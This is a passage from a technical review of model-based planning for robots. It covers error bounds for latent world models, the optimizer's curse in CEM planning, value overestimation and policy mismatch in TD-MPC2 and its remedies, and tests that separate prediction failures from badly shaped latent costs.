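$$\hat z_{t+1}=A\hat z_t+Ba_t,$$

fitted to the data by least squares. As in the earlier recursion, they let the one-step error grow with the distance $r(z)$ from the latent state to the data, up to $\delta_0+L\,r(z)$, where $\delta_0$ is the largest error on the data. After $H$ steps, the accumulated error gives

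$$C(\hat u)-C(u^\star)\le 2\,G_H\,(\delta_0+L\,r_{\max}),\qquad G_H=\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\|A^i\|,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest distance from the data along any candidate's trajectory and $G_H$ measures how much the model amplifies earlier errors.

The error assumption depends on the latent state but not the action. A dot right beside a wall is in a familiar position, so $r(z)$ is zero and the assumption limits the error of any move from there to $\delta_0$, including a move into the wall. In the wall example, the error of that move exceeds $\delta_0$. The estimate therefore accounts for out-of-distribution latent states but not for out-of-distribution transitions that start from familiar ones.

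The final version of the bound replaces $r_{\max}$ with the typical distance that random actions produce. This makes the bound computable, but the proof needs a maximum rather than an average, and a planner doesn't choose its plan at random.

You et al. checked the bound on artificial systems with known dynamics. They varied how nonlinear the true dynamics were and whether actions could move the state outside the region the data cover.

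| Can actions leave the data region? | Nonlinearity | Error on the data | Loss | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardly | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 20.5 |
| Yes | 1.5 | 0.64 | 11.9 | 564 |

The first and last rows are the best evidence for the theory. Their errors on the data are nearly the same, yet one planner loses nothing and the other loses 11.9. The bound held in every case, but in the two cases with a loss, it was 34 and 47 times larger than the loss. It identifies the conditions for a loss but is too loose to estimate its size usefully.

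The same test casts doubt on another claim in the paper, that a hole can arise only if the predictor is nonlinear. The argument is that a linear predictor gives a predicted cost shaped like a single bowl, with no false dips. But "position plus action" is a linear model, and the bottom of its bowl is the plan through the wall. The shape of the predicted cost does not determine the true cost of the plan at its lowest point. The error here comes from using a linear model of a nonlinear world. The losses of 0.61 and 11.9 also arose under the assumption of a linear model.

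The proof has a gap where it infers that the predictor's nonlinear part is zero everywhere because it is zero on the data. This does not follow, by the argument about training error. Even with a linear predictor in a linear world, zero training error does not guarantee correct predictions away from the data, as the rule $2s+3a$ shows. So simplifying the predictor does not by itself protect a planner from optimistic errors.

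### Picking the cheapest of 300 plans

Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost adds its own bias, even when the model is right on average. Suppose that 300 plans have the same true cost and that each predicted cost has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest of the 300 errors is about $-2.9\sigma$ on average, so the chosen plan's predicted cost is too low by about that much. The predicted cost of a plan picked at random would be unbiased.

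In this example the planner's choice does no harm, because all the plans are equally good. If one plan were truly better by $\sigma$, the planner would often choose a worse plan whose prediction error made it look better.

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) attributes to Smith and Winkler (2006). The direction of the bias follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the averages. For zero-mean errors and a fixed set of candidates,

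$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat C(\hat u)\;\le\;\min_u C(u)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,C(\hat u).$$

On average, the chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's true cost, and its true cost is no lower. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) approximate the bias as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ candidates of similar true cost. For 300 candidates, this gives $3.4\sigma$, somewhat above the exact average of $2.9\sigma$. The bias grows slowly with $N$, and the exact average for 9,000 candidates is about $3.8\sigma$.

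A real planner departs from this calculation partly because its candidates' errors are correlated. The candidates all start from the same latent state and pass through the same network. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.9, the lowest of 300 predicted costs would be only about $0.9\sigma$ too low. The shared part of the errors would shift all predicted costs equally, so it would not change which candidate the planner chooses. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) also uses separate terms for errors that differ between options and the error they share, though in a different setting.

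The errors also differ in size. In the earlier example with 290 familiar plans and ten unfamiliar ones, the selected plan's predicted cost is about 1.5 too low on average, 15 times the standard deviation of a familiar plan's error.

CEM also shifts each new batch towards plans with low predicted costs rather than choosing from a fixed set, and some of those costs are low only because of favourable errors. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* describes the risk that the search concentrates where the learned error is favourable, but does not claim that every optimised plan leaves the training distribution. The figure of $2.9\sigma$ is only a reference point, because correlation makes the bias smaller and adaptive sampling can make it larger.

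Jia and colleagues looked for the bias in Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with a robot arm. They ran CEM with a DINO-WM model on 112 short tasks taken from demonstrations, so they knew one plan that worked for each. A trial succeeded if the object and the hand both ended within 5 cm of their goals. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed on 68 tasks, and in all 68 its true cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. This is weaker evidence of the bias than it looks, because a failed plan tends to end far from the goal and so has a high true cost anyway.

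The demonstrated solutions have a true cost of zero, but the model predicted a cost of 0.58 for them and 0.32 for the plans CEM chose. It therefore overestimated the cost of plans that work and underestimated the cost of the ones CEM chose. Giving CEM four times as many samples per round lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, yet successes went from 45 to 43. On Push-T, the same change raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96.

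With a second model, the larger search raised Metaworld successes from 27 to 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More search therefore doesn't always make results worse, but on Metaworld a lower predicted cost did not indicate a better plan.

### The Push-T and Two-Room experiments

If training error sets no limit on the cost gap, models with similar training errors should sometimes differ a lot in how well they plan. You et al. tested this on Push-T and Two-Room with small models similar in design to LeWorldModel. They trained some on one-step predictions and others on rollouts, using three random seeds for each combination. All the models used the same six-step windows of data. CEM planned five steps ahead, drawing 300 action sequences per round and keeping the best 50.

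| Task | Training loss | Success with each seed (%) | Mean (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-Room | One step | 90, 86, 88 | 88.0 |
| Two-Room | Rollout | 86, 90, 90 | 88.7 |
| Push-T | One step | 84, 78, 92 | 84.7 |
| Push-T | Rollout | 92, 90, 92 | 91.3 |

The three one-step models on Push-T had similar validation losses (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103), but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. It would be clearly negative if lower loss reliably meant higher success. You et al. also computed a fidelity score, which measures how well predicted rollouts match real outcomes on states the planner can reach. Its rank correlation with success was 0.62.

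These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weak evidence for it. Every success rate in the table is an even number, which is consistent with 50 trials per model. With that many trials, the best and worst of three equally good models would differ by 14 points or more about one time in eight. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, measured this noise by evaluating the released LeWorldModel on Push-T with different evaluation seeds. Its success rate ranged from 84% to 96%.

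The correlations are uncertain for the same reason. With the twelve runs in the table, a rank correlation of 0.024 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.6 to 0.6, and a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with values from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the two ranges overlap. Pooling two tasks also complicates the comparison, because a given loss may not mean the same thing in both.

### Does a missing bound mean no correlation?

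You et al. present the near-zero correlation between training error and success as a consequence of their theory. They argue that training error does not bound the error in the states that the planner reaches. Because success depends on the error in those states, they conclude that the correlation must tend to zero.

Without a bound, a model with low training error can plan badly, but training error and planning success can still be correlated. The correlation depends on which models one compares and how often those with low training error plan badly. If better training usually reduces errors both on and off the data, training error and success will be correlated even though neither limits the other. Inferring a lack of correlation from the missing bound also treats success as a function of the mean squared error on reachable states, but the analysis of optimistic and pessimistic errors implies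 that this average does not determine which plan the planner chooses.

The correlation between prediction error and success can depend heavily on which models are included. Cheung and He continued training LeWorldModel on Push-T for five epochs with three seeds, and measured the one-step error after converting predicted latent states into physical positions and angles. In the first epoch, the error fell by 32% and success rose from 90% to 94.4%. Over the fifteen checkpoints from epochs one to five, the error kept falling but success stayed flat, and the correlation between the two was −0.010. When they included the original model, the correlation became −0.88.

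They don't base any claim on the second figure, since the first epoch alone produces it. But the first figure comes from a narrow range of errors, which makes a correlation hard to detect, particularly when the success rates are noisy. The same applies to the three Push-T models with nearly equal losses. The results are consistent with training error mattering less once it is already small. On Two-Room, Cheung and He cut the one-step error by 93% and detected no change in success.

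They also divided the Push-T trials by how often the training recordings contain the block's starting position. The original model solved all the trials from common positions and 80% of those from rare ones. Missing data is a plausible cause of the difference, but rare positions are mostly near the edges of the table, where pushing may be harder anyway.

Some results that You and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of their theory. They argue that training on rollouts reduces errors only on the recorded data and so leaves success unchanged. On Push-T, however, success rose from 84.7% to 91.3% with this training, although they note that one weak seed accounts for part of the difference. They also tried an extra loss, again computed only on recorded data, that makes the robot's physical state a linear function of the predicted latent state. With two to four seeds per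 task, success rose by 7.8 points on Cube, a simulated manipulation task, and by 1.2 to 5 points on three other tasks.

They explain the second result by arguing that a linear relationship learned on the data can also hold for states outside it. Whether or not that is the reason, training on recorded data can evidently improve planning without guaranteeing anything about unfamiliar plans.

Push-T may also be a poor place to look for harm from the cost gap. Jia and colleagues found that the demonstrated solution had a lower predicted cost than any plan CEM had tried in 29 of 34 failures there with one model and 23 of 28 with another. In those cases, the model would have ranked that solution first if CEM had proposed it. You and colleagues trained different models, so this doesn't settle why their runs failed, but it offers another reason why success might not track prediction error.

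The theory could help choose which checkpoint to put on a robot. In one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss solved 90% of trials, and the one from the epoch before solved 98%. You et al. attribute this gap to selecting by loss. But they identified the 98% checkpoint by its measured success, and the best of several noisy measurements is likely to be partly luck, as is the lowest predicted cost among many plans.

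When the researchers selected models by the fidelity score instead of by success, the results were no better, which they report as a negative result. The score also requires real outcomes on states the planner can reach, and anyone who can collect those can usually measure success directly. The researchers call for repeating the work with five seeds, and they do not consider their sensitivity measure for unfamiliar states a validated safety monitor.

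## Why learned value estimates go wrong, and what a policy constraint changes

Planners such as TD-MPC2 look for the highest predicted reward plus terminal value, so overestimating the terminal value does the same harm as underestimating the cost in a goal-image planner. Value estimates also have a source of error that goal-image distances don't, because a value function learns partly from its own estimates.

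### Estimates trained on estimates

The value function $Q(z,a)$ estimates the discounted reward that follows if the robot takes action $a$ in latent state $z$ and then lets its policy network $\pi$ choose every later action. Training uses recorded steps. For a step that earned reward $r$ and led to latent state $z'$, training moves $Q(z,a)$ towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(z',\pi(z')).$$

Only $r$ and $z'$ come from the recording. The rest of the target is the value function's own estimate for the action the policy network would take next, even if no recording contains that action. Researchers call this use of the function's own estimate bootstrapping.

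Suppose $Q$ is 10 too high for an action that the policy network would choose in some state, and the recordings don't contain that action. With $\gamma=0.99$, the targets for all recorded steps into that state are 9.9 too high. Once $Q$ fits them, the error moves back another step, to 9.8, and so on along every route by which the policy network would reach the state. A hundred steps back it is still 3.7. If every estimate also picks up a small error $\varepsilon$ of its own in the same direction, the total settles at $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\,\varepsilon$. (Value functions that estimate safety instead of reward have the same problem if they learn by bootstrapping.)

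These errors tend to be overestimates because training adjusts the policy network to choose actions with a high $Q$. Among actions that the data don't cover, this favours the overestimated ones, just as a planner favours plans with underestimated costs. Taking the lower of two estimates, as TD-MPC2 does, still gives an overestimate when both are too high.

Trying an overestimated action usually corrects the estimate. If the policy network controls the robot, it tends to choose actions whose values are too high. The robot then takes such an action, the real reward and next state are added to the recorded data, and training on that data lowers the estimate.

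### How much the terminal value counts

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang et al., 2025) examines value errors in TD-MPC2 with a discount factor of 0.99 and three planned steps. The terminal value then has a weight of $0.99^3=0.97$. If a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, the planned steps contribute 2.97 to the score and the terminal value contributes 97.03. A 1% error in the terminal value therefore shifts the score by about one step's reward. Reducing the weight to 0.5 would take a horizon of 69 steps, far longer than these models can predict well.

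Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (LOOP), bound the loss that such errors can cause:

$$J^\star-J_H\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[C+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\epsilon_v\Big].$$

Here $J^\star$ is the best possible return, $J_H$ is the planner's return, and $\epsilon_v$ is the largest error in the terminal value relative to the best achievable value. $\epsilon_p$ is the shortfall of the search, and $C$ is the effect of model errors, which grows with the horizon. With a perfect model and a perfect search, the loss is at most $198\,\epsilon_v$ for a horizon of one and $65\,\epsilon_v$ for a horizon of three. Planning three steps ahead instead of one therefore lowers this bound by about two thirds.

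But the proof only works for a robot that carries out all $H$ actions before it plans again. Suppose instead that a robot plans $H=3$ steps ahead and replans after every action. It can leave a room for free or wait at a small cost, and there are no other costs or rewards. The terminal value is $\epsilon$ too low three steps after leaving and $\epsilon$ too high two steps after leaving. "Wait once, then leave" then scores higher than "leave now" if waiting costs less than $2\gamma^3\epsilon$. The robot waits, replans from the same state, and waits again, forever. Its loss can approach $2\gamma^3\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is about $194\,\epsilon$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

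With replanning after every action, the guarantee for three steps is therefore hardly better than the $198\,\epsilon_v$ for one. Both papers also make a weaker claim, which does hold, that the benefit is a reduction by at least a factor of $\gamma^{H-1}$, or 0.98 here.

Lin and colleagues adapt the bound to a policy network and value function that keep training. In the limit of many rounds, they get

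$$V^\star-V_H\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[C+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\frac{\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon\Big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the largest difference between the estimated value and what the policy network really earns. At these settings the formula multiplies $\epsilon$ by about 1.3 million. It separates the influence of the model from that of the value function, but it is far too loose to estimate a loss (and it inherits the assumption about replanning).

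### The planner collects data for a different policy

In TD-MPC2, the planner, not the policy network, chooses the robot's actions. Lin and colleagues argue that this interferes with the usual correction of value errors.

Suppose a plan ends in latent state $\hat z_3$. Its score includes $Q(\hat z_3,\pi(\hat z_3))$, the estimate for the action that the policy network would take there. If this estimate is too high, the planner may well steer the robot towards that state. But the robot replans along the way, and when it arrives, the planner picks its own action, which is usually better than the policy network's. The recording then contains the planner's action in that state but no evidence about the policy network's, so the estimate stays too high and keeps entering the targets for earlier steps.

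Lin and colleagues call this a policy mismatch. Sikchi and colleagues had described the same problem in 2020 under the name "actor divergence".

*TD-M(PC)²* illustrates the effect with a small world of six states, two of them end states. The planner looks one step ahead and has the correct rewards, but its value estimate is wrong at the end states. When the robot starts on the left, the planner always finds the best route, which has a total reward of 10. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. The bad end state is worth 2 but has an estimated value of 11, and the rewards on the way there from the left add up to −3.

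| Start | Score of the good end | Score of the bad end | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 10 | 11 − 3 = 8 | Good end, earns 10 |
| Right | 10 | 11 | Bad end, earns 2 |

The robot never visits the bad end when it starts on the left, so its estimate of that end's value stays at 11. The first time it starts on the right, this error misleads it. A greedy policy that went straight to the end with the highest estimated value would have visited the bad end on its first attempt from the left, and the estimate would have dropped to 2.

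The example shows a delay, because the first start on the right also exposes the error. To explain why the errors last, Lin and colleagues argue that the gap between the planner's returns and the policy network's returns builds up over training. Their theorem limits the gap after each round to a multiple of the previous gap, plus terms for the model, search and value errors. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a planning horizon of three steps, the multiple is about 66.

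However, this upper limit only allows the gap to grow and doesn't show that it does. A second theorem gives the minimum difference between the two policies for a given gap in their returns. At this discount factor, even the largest possible gap implies a difference of only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The case for a lasting mismatch therefore depends on measurements.

### Measured value errors

Lin and colleagues let TD-MPC2's policy network control the simulated robot without the planner for 100 episodes, then compared the average discounted return with the value function's estimate at the start of an episode. They averaged the results over three training runs.

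| Task | Numbers per action | Value too high by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, Slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, Run | 61 | 2,159% |

The errors are much larger for the robots with more joints to control. A plausible reason is that recordings cover a smaller part of a 61-dimensional action space than of a four-dimensional one. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and four tasks are too few to establish a trend.

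The percentages are also high because these policy networks get such low returns. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested TD-MPC2 with and without its planner. On the humanoid Run task, it scored 136 with the planner and 8 without, and on Slide it scored 237 and 14. An estimate equal to the planner's return would be about 17 times the policy network's return, or an error of roughly 1,600%. (This comparison is rough because the scores are undiscounted and come from separately trained models.) The 2,159% figure therefore doesn't mean that the robot gets only a small fraction of the estimated value when its planner is running.

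Lin and colleagues also compared planning horizons of one and three on the Run task, and found that value was heavily overestimated with both. With a horizon of one, the value error grew almost linearly over two million steps. With a horizon of three, it grew faster at first and then more slowly.

### Keeping the policy network near the data

The remedy in *TD-M(PC)²* leaves the planner alone and changes how the policy network learns. TD-MPC2 trains this network to choose actions with a high $Q$, with a small bonus for randomness. Lin and colleagues add a term that rewards resemblance to the planner:

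$$\mathcal L_\pi=-\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\,\big].$$

Training minimises this loss. The new term contains $\mu(a\mid s)$, the planner's probability density for action $a$ in state $s$ when the data were recorded. The planner draws its actions from a Gaussian, so the software can store that Gaussian with each recorded step. The weights are $\alpha=0.0001$ and $\beta=1$.

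Moving one component of the action from the centre of the Gaussian to three standard deviations away lowers $\log\mu$ by 4.5. Ignoring the small randomness bonus, this move increases the objective in the formula as written only if it raises $Q$ by more than 4.5. The value targets still contain $Q(z',\pi(z'))$, but $\pi(z')$ now resembles an action that the planner took, and the recordings include the outcomes of such actions.

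The constraint starts only once the $Q$ estimates have passed a threshold, because early in training the planner may not have found anything worth copying, and a constrained policy network can then get stuck. On the Humanoid-Run task in DeepMind Control, a standard set of simulated control tasks, the constraint starts after about 100,000 steps.

The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. On 14 locomotion tasks with the 61-dimensional humanoid, the final return averaged more than twice that of TD-MPC2. This average leaves out one reaching task because its rewards are on a different scale. On seven dog and humanoid tasks from DeepMind Control, the average gain was slight. Three dog tasks improved significantly, while the humanoid tasks stayed about the same.

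The overestimation also shrank on all four tasks in the table of value errors. This fits the diagnosis, but the constraint may have reduced the error by lowering the estimates or by improving the policy network, which would bring its real return closer to them.

Lin and colleagues then varied the strength of the constraint on Dog-Trot and the humanoid Run task. A version with $\beta=0.05$ did about as well as the standard one, as did an extreme version that ignores $Q$ when training the policy network and only imitates the planner. Imitation alone was apparently enough for training the policy network, at least on these two tasks.

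Some other cautious methods for learning from fixed datasets suit this setting less well. Lin and colleagues tried one, AWAC, which performed worse and made training less stable. They also advise against methods that lower $Q$ for all unfamiliar actions, because the planner would then avoid trying anything new, but this advice is based on intuition and they did not test it. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version of the work, keeps the diagnosis and the remedy.

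### Copying the planner

In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC), by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), the policy network learns mainly by copying the planner's action distribution. The planner uses the network's suggestions to find better plans, which the network then copies.

Replanning for every training sample would take too long, so BMPC stores the planner's outputs and recomputes 20 of them every ten updates. It therefore replans 0.8% of the samples, while comparable earlier methods replan at least 99%. To compute value targets, BMPC simulates one step of the current policy in the world model. Wang and colleagues avoid longer simulations because the model's errors would accumulate.

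Spieler and Behnke's scores show how much this narrows the gap between the planner and the policy network. Each score is an average over three training runs, with ten test episodes per run, and the maximum is 1,000.

| Task | TD-MPC2, planner | TD-MPC2, policy only | BMPC, planner | BMPC, policy only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog Run | 358 | 89 | 678 | 670 |
| Dog Walk | 933 | 298 | 937 | 930 |
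| Humanoid Run | 344 | 65 | 528 | 458 |
| Humanoid Walk | 899 | 142 | 917 | 930 |

Lin and colleagues describe a mismatch in TD-MPC2 models that other researchers trained and tested. The planner produces good walking even though the policy network produces hardly any.

Wang and colleagues also separated two possible benefits of a better policy network, better plan suggestions and better value targets. In two variants of TD-MPC2, the copied policy suggested plans to the planner, but the value function still learned from the old policy. Neither variant improved on TD-MPC2 on Dog Run or Humanoid Run. In a third variant, the copied policy also supplied the actions in the value targets, and performance rose. This is the most direct evidence that the policy in the value targets matters, though it comes from only two tasks. Over seven dog and humanoid tasks, full BMPC took an average of 90,000 steps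 to reach 90% of its final return, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

Wang and colleagues point out that $Q$ estimates what the weak policy network would earn after the last planned step, even though the planner will still be in control. Even a perfectly accurate $Q$ would therefore be too low for planning. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, compare $Q$ with the policy network's return and find it too high. Both can be true of the same estimate. On the humanoid Run task, for example, an estimate corresponding to a score of 50 would be far above the 8 that the policy network earns and far below the planner's 136.

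### Constraining the planner instead

Sikchi and colleagues take the opposite route and keep the planner close to the policy network. LOOP looks for the distribution over action sequences $\tau$ with the highest predicted return $L(\tau)$, but limits how far it may differ from a prior distribution. The prior mixes the policy network's suggestions with the plan from the previous step. The solution is

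$$p(\tau)\propto p_{\text{prior}}(\tau)\,e^{L(\tau)/\eta},$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a stricter constraint. Suppose there are only two plans. The prior gives the familiar one a probability of 90% and the unfamiliar one 10%, but the unfamiliar plan has a predicted return that is higher by 2. With $\eta=0.5$, the planner chooses the unfamiliar plan 86% of the time. With $\eta=1$ this falls to 45%, and with $\eta=2$ to 23%. An optimistic error can still win, but it has to be larger to overcome the prior.

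The constraint also reduces exploration. Lin and colleagues object that it inevitably harms learning, and note that LOOP, which has the constraint, performs worse than the original TD-MPC, which doesn't. This comparison is weak evidence because the two systems differ in other respects. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke trained TD-MPC2 with a gradient-based planner that starts from the policy network's suggestions and stays close to them. On Dog Run, its final return was lower than with the usual sampling planner, which gives the objection some support. However, gradient-based planners also tend to get stuck in local optima, and that alone could explain the result.

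With a fixed dataset, a policy constraint doesn't reduce exploration, because the robot isn't exploring. There are also no new recordings to correct a wrong value estimate. For this case, Sikchi and colleagues take the prior entirely from the policy network, so that the planner stays close to the recorded actions.

### Values that are too low

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke also checked the overestimation independently by repeating the value measurement on Dog Run with three training runs. TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training, though by less than Lin and colleagues had found, and underestimated them by the end. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the mechanism may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

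Two of their other results support the idea that the mismatch causes value errors. BMPC, whose policy network copies the planner, had smaller errors than TD-MPC2. So did a version of TD-MPC2 that trained without a planner, so it learned from the policy network's own actions. But this version also performed worse on the task, which shows that more accurate values don't guarantee better control.

Next, they let BMPC's much stronger policy control the dog and compared the returns with the estimates of several value functions. To make the comparison fair, they gave BMPC five $Q$ networks, the same number as TD-MPC2. BMPC's own estimates were slightly too high. The estimates from TD-MPC2 trained without a planner were far too low and nearly the same for every episode. TD-MPC2 with its usual planner also underestimated the returns, but by much less.

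Spieler and Behnke infer that the version without a planner was never trained on the actions that lead to high returns. That is likely, but the test can't isolate this cause. TD-MPC2's value function estimates the return if its own policy network takes over after the first action, but BMPC's policy stayed in control during the test. Even a correct estimate for TD-MPC2's weaker policy would have been lower than the measured return.

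They also found that episodes with larger value errors had lower returns. For BMPC with the sampling planner on Dog Run, the rank correlation was −0.66. This doesn't show that value errors cause failures, because a dog that falls for any other reason also earns little reward, so the value estimated at the start of the episode turns out to be far too high.

Value errors can therefore go in either direction, and the direction can change during training. The planner still favours candidates whose values are too high. When a good action's value is too low, the robot passes over it, and its recordings contain no sign of the missed reward.

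A policy constraint doesn't correct value underestimates, because it ties the policy network to actions that the planner has already taken. The robot has to find better actions by exploring. In TD-MPC2, only 24 of the 512 candidate plans in each round come from the policy network, and the planner samples the rest at random around its current best guess. Spieler and Behnke attribute the smaller underestimates in the version trained with a planner to this sampling.

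## Telling a prediction failure from a badly shaped cost

A goal-image planner can fail even when every latent state is familiar and every prediction is correct. The planner uses the latent distance to the goal to measure how close the robot is to finishing the task, but the encoder may place two images close together because they look alike. A ball just behind a wall looks much like a ball just in front of it, even if the path around the wall is long.

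A badly shaped cost and a prediction failure can produce the same visible behavior. In both cases, the planner finds a plan with a low predicted cost, the robot carries it out, and the task remains unfinished. But more training data for the predictor would help only if the prediction was wrong.

### Two failing plans

To tell a prediction failure from a badly shaped cost, one can run the failed plan and a better plan from the same start and compare the three costs from CARE-WM: the predicted latent cost $\hat C$, the real latent cost $C$ (computed from the encoded final image) and the physical cost $J$.

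Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup to the far edge of a table, and a heavy box stands in the way. The goal photograph shows the arm holding the cup at the far edge. The costs of these three plans are invented:

| Plan | $\hat C$ | $C$ | Cup's distance from its target ($J$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push the cup straight ahead | 2 | 9 | 30 cm |
| Move the arm without the cup | 3 | 3 | 30 cm |
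| Push the cup around the box | 5 | 5 | 10 cm |

In the first plan, the model predicts that the arm and the cup will pass through the box, but both stop in front of it. In the second plan, the arm reaches its goal pose and leaves the cup behind, as the model predicted. The arm takes up far more of the image than the cup, so the final image still closely resembles the goal photograph.

The planner prefers both of these plans to the detour. The straight push has a higher real latent cost than the detour (9 against 5), so an accurate prediction would have prevented that choice. Moving the arm without the cup has a lower real latent cost than the detour (3 against 5), so the planner would make the same choice even with perfect predictions, which means the cost is badly shaped.

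Now suppose someone retrains the model on collisions and the predicted cost of the straight push rises to 9. The planner then moves the arm without the cup, so the success rate stays at zero even though the retraining fixed the prediction. An unchanged success rate therefore doesn't prove that the original predictions were accurate.

The test needs the better plan because latent costs and centimetres have no common scale, so only the order of the plans can be compared. With many candidate plans, one can use rank correlations, as Lin and Zhao did. Starting each plan from exactly the same state only requires resetting the scene in a simulator, but it is harder on a real robot.

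### Rank agreement during the search

In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use rank correlations to examine LeWorldModel and several variants. For each of 30 start-goal pairs, they draw 64 action sequences from CEM's initial distribution, run them in both the model and the simulator, and correlate $\hat C$ with $J$. The average correlation across pairs, which they call Plan-Real Spearman, measures whether the cost can guide the search in roughly the right direction.

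A second measure, CEM-stage Spearman, repeats the comparison on the first batch, on a batch halfway through the search, and on the 30 elites at the end. The last value measures whether the cost still ranks better plans ahead of worse ones when all of them have a low predicted cost.

Both measures skip $C$, so they can't separate a prediction failure from a badly shaped cost. Wang and colleagues' own analysis shows how the two combine. If the predicted end state is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the encoder stretches physical distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, the predicted latent distance $\hat d$ satisfies

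$$\mu J-\varepsilon\;\le\;\hat d\;\le\;L J+\varepsilon.$$

With perfect predictions but distorted latent distances ($\mu=1$, $L=1.5$), a plan that ends 14 cm from the goal can have a latent distance of 14, while one that ends 10 cm away has 15. With no distortion ($\mu=L=1$) and $\varepsilon=3$, prediction errors alone can reverse the order of the same two plans. Wang and colleagues don't estimate these constants. Encoding the final images from their simulator runs would give $C$ and show which cause dominates.

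They trained each variant once, for a single epoch. The variants add small networks that are active only during training. One predicts the action from two consecutive latent states, and the other predicts the demonstrated action from the current latent state and the goal's. On Push-T, they found:

| Added during training | Random plans | First batch | Midway | Elites | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
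| Nothing (LeWorldModel) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 49% |
| Action from two states | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 64% |
| Both networks | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 93% |

A linear read-out recovered the simulator's state about equally well from all three models, so the differences in success don't come from missing information about positions. Rank agreement explains only part of the differences, because the last two models rank random plans equally well but their success rates differ by 29 points. The differences also shrink with training. After ten epochs, the model with both networks was only 2.7 points ahead of the published result for LeWorldModel.

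Some of the drop to near-zero correlation among the elites is unavoidable, because CEM keeps plans with similar predicted costs and any correlation gets weaker over a narrow range. If the two costs were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.40, keeping the tenth of the plans with the lowest predicted cost would reduce it to about 0.18, with no change in the model or the encoder. A low correlation late in the search is therefore weak evidence that the planner has reached states where the predictor fails.

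The results also depend on the choice of $J$. On Push-T, Wang and colleagues use the plain distance over seven numbers, including positions on a canvas 512 units wide and the block's angle, apparently in radians. Turning the block by 180 degrees would then change $J$ about as much as moving it three units, even though a trial succeeds only if the angle is within 20 degrees of the target. On Two-Room, they use the straight-line distance, which ignores the wall, so a latent cost that also ignores the wall would score well.

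Sometimes the candidate plans lead to such similar outcomes that there is hardly anything to rank. On Cube, the arm often never touched the cube, so for some starts 63 or even all 64 random plans left the cube in the same place, and Wang and colleagues report no correlation for that task. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), the same model's cost had a correlation of 0.84 with the simulator's cost where the plans led to widely different outcomes, but 0.12 where they typically moved the object by less than three pixels.

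A high success rate doesn't show that the cost ranks plans well. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found that planning succeeded in 91% of PointMaze episodes, yet the candidate with the lowest predicted cost at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. They credit much of the success to the wide search and replanning.

### Good cost, bad predictions

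On Metaworld, the test suggests a prediction failure rather than a badly shaped cost. Jia and colleagues computed how often a successful plan has a lower cost than a failed one. This was 94% of the time when they used encodings of the real final images, but 54% when they used the predicted latent states, where chance would give 50%.

Many of these plans came from CEM, which had chosen them for their low predicted cost, so the comparison partly reflects the optimizer's curse. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, they took 30 action sequences from demonstrations of similar movements. Picking the sequence with the lowest real latent cost solved about 80% of the tasks, compared with 50% when picking by DINO-WM's predicted cost and 45% when picking at random.

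So the latent distance could be used to identify a good outcome, but the model couldn't predict which sequence would lead to one. The goals were only 30 steps away, so this doesn't show that the distance would also be useful for goals further away.

It is less clear that unfamiliar states caused the prediction errors. The 30 sequences were demonstrated actions, and the model's training data included these types of task. Only the combination of start and actions was new. Prediction failures also don't have to come from gaps in the training data. Jia and colleagues made predictions worse without changing the data, by storing DINO-WM's predictor with fewer bits per number. At full precision, in 22% of CEM's failures on a set of Push-T tasks, at least one plan CEM had tried had a predicted cost as low as or lower than that of a known solution. At four bits, the share was 91%.

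### Keeping the model and changing the cost

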